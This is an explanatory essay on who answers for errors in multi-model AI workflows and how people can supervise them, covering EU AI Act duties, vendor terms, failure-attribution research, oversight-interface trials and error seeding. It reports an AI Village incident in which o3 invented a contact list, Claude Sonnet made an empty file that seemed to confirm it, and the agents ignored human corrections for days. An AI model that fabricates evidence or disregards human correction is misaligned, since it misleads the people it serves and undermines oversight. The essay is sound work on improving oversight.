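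Who answers for a failure also depends on what the operator could have found out. A vendor may change a model without the analyst knowing, but the analyst could still find the error by comparing the figure with the filing. An operator may be unable to find other faults even by checking. Most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked the agent's code and still missed the silent defects. An operator who orders work they can't judge is responsible for ordering it, but a vendor that advertised its model as reliable for that work would share the responsibility.

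### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns some of these responsibilities. Its strictest duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These duties almost certainly wouldn't apply to the analyst's ordinary cost report, but they could apply if the analyst used the same four models to rank job applicants.

A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately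 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so one operator can't meet the requirement alone. The article makes some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A *deployer* uses a system professionally, under its own authority. Deployers are usually employers, but a self-employed analyst can be one too. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who allows one day for 15 hours of checking would have trouble showing that it gave the necessary support. Deployers must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but someone who works in vendors' chat windows may control very few.

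None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management.

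Combining several models does not in itself make the operator a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a deployer becomes one:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already in use or on the market
- substantially modifying such a system, if it remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

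An operator could easily do the last of these by accident. If the four vendors don't offer their models for hiring decisions, someone who chains the models together to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers interconnected agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between suppliers were still in preparation when CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) came out in June.

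An operator who becomes a provider may lack the information needed to comply with the law. The original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The new provider must also agree in writing with its model suppliers on what information and help they will give. One person with four standard subscriptions is in a weak position to negotiate these agreements.

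### Vendors' terms and court rulings

Contracts and national law, not these articles, determine who compensates a client. Vendors' contracts leave most of the checking to the operator. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review as appropriate. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms required users to confirm output independently before relying on it.

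OpenAI limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic used the same minimum but counted only six months of payments. An analyst paying each of them $20 a month could therefore have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI and $120 from Anthropic towards the $50,000, and only after showing that each was liable. Business contracts set other limits, and some countries' laws override such caps. Vendors also revise their terms, so an operator has to read the current versions.

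Courts have penalized people who relied on several AI tools. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were false. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the writing and then other AI platforms to check it for errors, but had not personally verified the quotations.

*Lacey v. State Farm*, decided by a court-appointed special master in May 2025, also involved a handoff between people. One lawyer used AI tools from Thomson Reuters and Google to prepare an outline, and a second law firm turned it into a brief without knowing that AI had produced the research. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and the special master ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

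These rulings are an imperfect guide for the analyst, because lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, and anyone could have found the errors by looking up the cases. Neither ruling decided whether an AI vendor was liable.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Engineers call the search for the cause of a failed run *failure attribution*. A method must use the run's record to identify the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the two usual measures. Step accuracy is how often the method identifies the right step. Agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent, even if the step is wrong.

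Who&When (2025) is the best-known test of methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Its makers generated its 184 failures by running OpenAI's GPT-4o in two agent systems, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), so it doesn't cover systems that mix models from several vendors. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in about 54% of cases and the right step in about 14%.

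Methods have improved since then. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had the highest step accuracy of those compared on both parts of Who&When. A simpler variant, in which a language model screens the log directly, found the right step in 19% of failures from the hand-built system and 29% of those from automatically assembled teams. Every method compared was still much better at identifying the agent than the step.

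The cause of a failure is hard to identify partly because records are incomplete. The Who&When dataset contains what the agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers can't reliably identify the cause from the agents' output alone in at least 21% of the dataset's cases. They also collected 220 new failures with complete records, then removed parts of the records to measure the effect.

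| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and other background | 57% | 23% |
| Without what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. All these results come from methods that had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, step accuracy on complete records fell from 30% to 26%. Some mistakes may also reflect real ambiguity, because the experts who labeled the failures initially agreed only fairly well about the step (0.64, where 1 is perfect).

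Planting errors gives more certain labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that failed as a result. This resembles Thompson's first question, since each run succeeded without the error. Even so, some of these cases have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). The cost report could as well, since either correcting the extraction table or having a model check it against the filings could have saved the report.

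The answer also depends on the rule for choosing between causes. If one agent makes a mistake and a later agent has the explicit job of catching it, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the later agent. In the cost report, the reviewing model only had to compare the draft with the table, so the fault would stay with the extraction model. But if the analyst counts as part of the system and has the job of checking everything, the rule would assign nearly every failure to the analyst. The rule is sensible for developers deciding which part to repair, but using it to assign blame would automatically create a moral crumple zone.

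### Estimating the risk a model inherits

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each model's output is to be wrong, taking into account what that model received from earlier ones. An operator could use such estimates to decide which results to recheck, whereas failure attribution starts after someone has noticed that a result is wrong.

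The method starts with a score, *b*, based on signals from the model itself, such as how confident it claims to be. The score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. A trained network then reads the message that the model received and what the model wrote in response. It produces two adjustments, *d*₀ for the case where the sender was right and *d*₁ for the case where the sender was wrong. The method weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, *r*:

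adjustment = (1 − *r*) × *d*₀ + *r* × *d*₁

It adds the adjustments for all incoming messages to *b* and converts the total back into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*b* + adjustments))

This result becomes *r* when the method scores the next model in the chain.

Suppose the computing model's own signals suggest a 10% risk, so *b* is −2.2, and the extraction model has a 30% risk. If the computing model used the freight figure without checking it, *d*₀ might be −0.5 and *d*₁ might be 3. The adjustment is then 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 3, or 0.55, and the risk rises to 16%. If the computing model instead compared the figure with the filing, *d*₁ might be −1, and the risk falls to 5%. The closest earlier method could never lower a model's estimated risk in response to an upstream mistake, so it couldn't represent a model correcting one.

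The formula averages the adjustments before converting them into a probability, which is an approximation. In the first example, the computing model's risk is about 6% if the extraction model was right and 69% if it was wrong. Weighting those two probabilities gives 25%, while the formula gives 16%. The network learns its adjustments using this approximation, which may partly compensate for the error, but the results are safer to use for ranking outputs than as exact probabilities.

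Ganguly and colleagues measured how well the risk estimates rank the final answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including the messages between models, instead of reading only the last model's text, raised the score by about 0.05 on average. In chains, carrying the estimated risk through several steps raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655. At 0.655, a wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a right one about two times in three. That might help an analyst decide which answers to check first, but it is too weak to justify leaving the others unchecked.

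The tests used small versions of one vendor's model, Alibaba's Qwen3, on mathematics, medical and general questions. Training the method requires many past runs with known answers. The method also uses the probabilities a model assigned to its words, which ordinary chat windows don't show. The adjustments reflect patterns in past runs rather than causes, so a high inherited risk wouldn't prove that the extraction model was at fault.

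### Records that stop at a company's boundary

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but too hard to interpret, or many reasonable actions may have combined to cause the harm, with no single decisive step. Better record-keeping can help with the first two, but in the third case there is no decisive step for a log to reveal.

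The framework sorts arrangements by who governs the agents. One organization may govern all of them, several may work under shared rules, or the agents may interact with unknown parties on the open internet. When several organizations are involved, each one's logs, identity systems and monitoring cover only its own systems, and by default nobody can combine them.

The analyst's case fits this scheme poorly because one person deploys all four models, yet the records are as divided as they would be between four organizations. The analyst may be unable to obtain the exact model version, the hidden instructions that a vendor's product added, the passages it retrieved from a file, or the errors its tools returned. No common label links the $41.2 million in one vendor's log to the same figure in the next. When Chen and colleagues removed many of the same kinds of information, step accuracy fell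 from 30% to 17%, although their records were otherwise complete and were not a mix of vendors' logs.

For organizations that share an environment, Reid and colleagues suggest common identities for agents and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each organization would sign the records of its own agents, which would commit it to its account but wouldn't prove that an action took place. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure a right to incident records and independent review. A large customer might be able to negotiate those terms, but a single subscriber probably couldn't.

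Gaps also arise when an agent makes a commitment to another company. In an invented example from the framework, a buyer authorizes a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer's failure to recheck the limit caused the problem, but the buyer can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have helped prevent the loss by requiring a cooling-off period. Even complete logs may not settle such a dispute if the two companies' agents use a word like "authorised" differently, because each log can look correct by itself.

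A shared record doesn't prevent every problem either. The framework describes an incident in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from different vendors work together. Four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organizing an event when o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

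o3 invented the list, and Claude Sonnet's empty file made it believable. The people watching spotted the error, but their corrections had no effect until someone stepped in to end the search. The Village banned o3 after months of repeated false information, but the ban didn't stop the other agents from treating a file's existence as evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that labeling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it would have distinguished the empty file from a real list.

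## Trials of designs that help people supervise

Labels on shared files are one of many designs that could help people supervise AI models. Researchers have tested some of these designs on people and only proposed others. Most tests measure how fast participants work and whether they like the tool, but the analyst with the wrong freight figure needs a design that helps people find errors.

### Faster work without better control

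*ParallelPilot* adds a planner, a log and a dashboard to a developer's usual coding agents. The planner divides the work so that agents don't overwrite each other's changes, the log summarizes each session, and the dashboard shows which agents have finished or need an answer. In the trial, 16 developers each worked on two small apps, one with the tool and one without. They had 20 minutes for each app, which had six tickets, or requested changes. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

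| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I was switching context, not progressing" | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

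Throughput rose by 63%, and people noticed far sooner that an agent needed them. The differences in control and in redirecting agents were small enough to be due to chance.

The trial did not measure whether the developers found errors. They didn't have to review the code, and the researchers only checked that the changes for each completed ticket existed. When asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it. The extra speed could make checking worse, because a developer who finishes 63% more tickets without spending more total time on review has 39% less review time for each one.

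Some participants also felt that they knew less about the work when they used the dashboard, and one ended up "not thinking as hard". Without it, they had to piece together what an agent had been doing each time they returned to it, which was tiring but kept the details fresh. Such a dashboard could show the analyst that the extraction model had finished, but not that it had used the old filing.

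Part of the gain may come from what participants learned rather than from the software itself. Before using the tool, they watched a five-minute video on how to supervise parallel sessions. Of the eight participants who used the tool first, six said they later applied what they had learned when working without it.

### Activity records that are easier to read

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people found errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps with screenshots.

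In one task, participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. An extraction model that fills a gap with an old freight figure creates the same problem.

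The researchers then tried three ways to summarize the record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text linked its claims to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else. Participants took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text.

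For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
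| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report only percentages, so these counts are inferred from their averages. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people no longer rejected. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident in their judgments when they missed errors.

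The extra confidence may come from the green check marks that showed which requirements had been met. The researchers added these marks by hand based on the agent's own account, even where it was false. A similar checklist for the cost report would have a green mark beside "last year's freight costs found". The list of assumptions might help more, but only if it included "last year's figures come from last year's filing". A model that did not account for a possible restatement wouldn't list that assumption.

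Links to evidence help if they make checking easy enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work, including five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from each figure to its page in the filing could reduce a three-minute check to a few seconds. But the $41.2 million figure does appear in the old filing, so the analyst would also have to look for a newer filing.

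### Sending disputed items to a person

An operator who can't check everything could check only the items the models disagree on. Kohli's panel of nine models shows how much this might help.

| Items | Number | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 29 | 9% |
| Disputed | 681 | 251 | 37% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

A person who reviewed all the disputed items could catch at most 251 of the 280 errors (90%), but would have to review 681 items, or 68% of the total. A random selection of the same size would contain about 191 errors, so choosing by disagreement adds about 60. Choosing this way also helps when time is short, because 100 disputed items would contain about 37 errors, compared with about 28 in 100 random items.

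Catching 90% also requires the person to recognize every error. At the 39% rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, the person would catch 98 of the 280, or 35%. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so models would probably disagree about far fewer figures in a cost report. That would shorten the review, but the person would still miss the errors that all the models share.

Kohli contrasts panels with Trust or Escalate, a 2025 method by Jung, Brahman and Choi that sends an item to a person when a single model is unsure of its verdict. The method has a mathematical guarantee about how often the verdicts it accepts will agree with human ones. Using one model costs less than using a panel, and the method can flag an item on which a panel would agree without much confidence. But the guarantee is about average agreement, so the verdict on any particular figure could still differ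 from a person's. Turan's method escalates items based on a risk score and also considers how many items the person has already reviewed.

All of these methods depend on uncertainty or disagreement among the models, and there is neither if every model reads $41.2 million clearly in the old filing. No one reviewed the disputed items in Kohli's study, and Turan's used a simulated reviewer, so neither study shows how many errors a real operator would find.

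### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Cognitive forcing* designs counter this, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that these designs reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations did.

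Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. People may also refuse to use these designs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people in earlier research often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

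It is also unclear how well the results carry over to agents. Earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a right answer, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). A person can choose one of four options before seeing the AI's answer, but can't write a 20-page report to compare with an agent's. The *Execution Plans* experiment is closer to agent work because it applies forcing to the plans an AI makes for a writing task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding forcing to agents' activity records but haven't tested it.

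The analyst could still use the method for a few important results. If they had read about rising freight bills, they might write "up about 10%" before opening the models' table. The 3.4% would then contradict a written prediction, which is harder to overlook than contradicting a vague memory. This takes about a minute per result, but it won't help if the prediction also relies on the old figure.

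### Testing the reviewer

An operator using any of these designs still doesn't know how many errors get through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant, or *seed*, flaws in their agents' work and measure the share that gets past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Companies would also measure the time from an agent's action to a monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix.

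The proposal focuses on people because AI monitors already do most of the reviewing at these companies, and no company has published such a test of the people who review after the monitors. Researchers have used the technique on people in other settings, such as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

Seeded errors also allow an estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a colleague changes 10 figures in a copy of the extraction table, and the analyst finds six of them plus three real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones:

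estimated real errors = real errors found × errors seeded ÷ seeded errors found

This gives 3 × 10 ÷ 6 = 5 real errors in total, so about two remain undetected. The estimate is rough, because finding six out of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. It is probably also too low. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a model did far better on bugs that the researchers had inserted than on real ones, and the same may be true of people.

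Seeding may also help because the analyst learns which planted errors they missed. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. A person working alone needs a colleague or a program to plant the errors and keep a list of them, so that none reaches the client.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed the *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. The auditors judge whether someone on the team understood each important aspect of the work when the team approved it. A failed audit pauses any release that depends on the work. Nobody has piloted these audits yet.

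Auditors can't examine everything, so they would choose some of the work at random. If a share *f* of all the work would fail, then for *n* audits:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. Random sampling therefore works well for detecting that a team has generally lost track of its work, but poorly for finding a rare gap.

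To show that the problem is real, Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. From early 2024 to mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. Reviewers may therefore have spread the same attention over more code rather than become less attentive.

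One objection is that people will cram for the meeting, so Bodkin and colleagues want it held at short notice. Another is that the audits will create scapegoats. They answer that the whole team is responsible for understanding the work and that nobody should be disciplined for a failed audit. This answer doesn't help an analyst who works alone, because the team is one person.

Work can also pass an audit and still be wrong. The analyst could correctly explain that 3.4% is the growth from $41.2 million to $42.6 million without knowing about the restatement. An auditor who asked why the analyst had used that filing might expose the error.

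### Which actions should need approval

Many companies want to protect the supervisor's attention by asking for fewer approvals. In its response to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic and Perplexity both warned in their responses about approval fatigue. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also required users to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything else the user has specified.

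Uncertainty and high impact both raise the value of a check. Irreversible actions need one beforehand. If the analyst keeps a saved copy, a model can overwrite the working table without asking, and the analyst can inspect the changes later. But a report needs a check before the client reads it, because the analyst can't take it back afterwards.

These rules would not have stopped the freight error. Copying a number from a filing into a table is routine and reversible, and nothing about this step would have made the extraction model uncertain. Only sending the report clearly needs approval, and by then the phrase "nearly flat" has replaced the figure. So the analyst has to apply the criteria to claims as well as actions, by asking which figures would change the client's decision if they were wrong.

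Checking every action would remove the need to predict which ones matter, and it would have covered the freight figure. But it would take 15 hours for a report with 300 figures, and people don't stay attentive that long. Rare errors are especially hard to keep looking for. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases, so a reviewer would read 68 cases on average for each case with a hallucination. In Turan's model, sending everything to a tired reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending a selection, although this depends on the assumed fatigue curve.

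Some companies are instead removing human review where they consider automated checks sufficient. Bodkin and colleagues summarize the stages of AI adoption described by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny says Anthropic has reached the stage where automated systems do the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions. At the next stage, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

The best evidence for this approach is Anthropic's experiment, in which the paid testers added almost nothing to the automatic filter. Human reviewers also fail on work they are qualified to judge. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a court case in which a lawyer filed invented precedents without noticing they were fake, and the trial court relied on them in its order.

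Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly argues that handing the judgment to an AI only raises the question of whether the AI is right. A filter that outperforms people at spotting dangerous commands may be no better at noticing that a filing is out of date. AI review can also supplement a person's review, as in the code reviews that Yang and colleagues studied.

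Whether an automated check is enough depends on what it checks against. A spreadsheet can recompute every growth rate from the table, so the analyst can safely leave the arithmetic to software. A program could also compare all 300 figures with the filings, and Singh and Pawar's experiment shows how much such checks can help at each handoff. But the analyst should first set the rule that restated figures take precedence, because with the wrong rule the program would approve every outdated figure in the table. The analyst should also check a few of the results.

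### How the analyst might spend one hour

The following plan is illustrative and untested. The report has 300 figures, and the analyst has one hour to review them. Comparing a figure with the filings takes 3 minutes and finds 90% of errors. The client's decision depends on eight key figures. An error in one of these would cause 5 hours of rework, compared with 20 minutes for an error in any other figure.

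Before the hour starts, a second vendor's model extracts the same 300 figures from the filings without seeing the first model's table. The two models disagree on four minor figures. At least one model must be wrong about each of these, so suppose the figure in the analyst's table is wrong half the time. 2% of the figures the models agree on are also wrong. A spreadsheet recomputes the totals and growth rates.

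| Task | Minutes | Average rework avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Write down which filing takes precedence and roughly how each cost should have changed | 5 | Not estimated |
| Compare the eight key figures with the filings | 24 | 43 minutes |
| Compare the four disputed figures with the filings | 12 | 36 minutes |
| Compare three other figures, chosen at random | 9 | 1 minute |
| Read the conclusions, the models' assumptions and their lists of files they couldn't open | 10 | Not estimated |

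The analyst should do everything except the final reading before the other models use the table. The models can work on copies of the files without asking for approval, and only the analyst can send the report.

Under these assumptions, each check of a disputed figure avoids 9 minutes of rework on average, compared with 5.4 for a key figure, so disagreement is worth following up even when a figure is minor. But the old freight figure wouldn't be among the disputed ones if both models copied it from the same filing. The analyst is still certain to check it in this plan, because it is a key figure. If the analyst spent the whole hour on 20 random figures instead, the chance of checking it would be only 7%.

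The random checks take more work than they save in rework, but they test the assumed 2% error rate. If the real rate were 5%, 51 checks, or three in each of 17 reports, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one error. A vendor may well update its model before those 17 reports are finished.

The plan leaves 285 figures unchecked against the filings, and about six of them are probably wrong. Checking them all would take another 14 hours. The analyst might accept the risk of errors in minor figures, but should change the plan if a key figure turns out to be wrong. After finding the restated freight costs, for example, the analyst should spend the remaining minutes on other figures from the same old filing, because the company may have restated those too.
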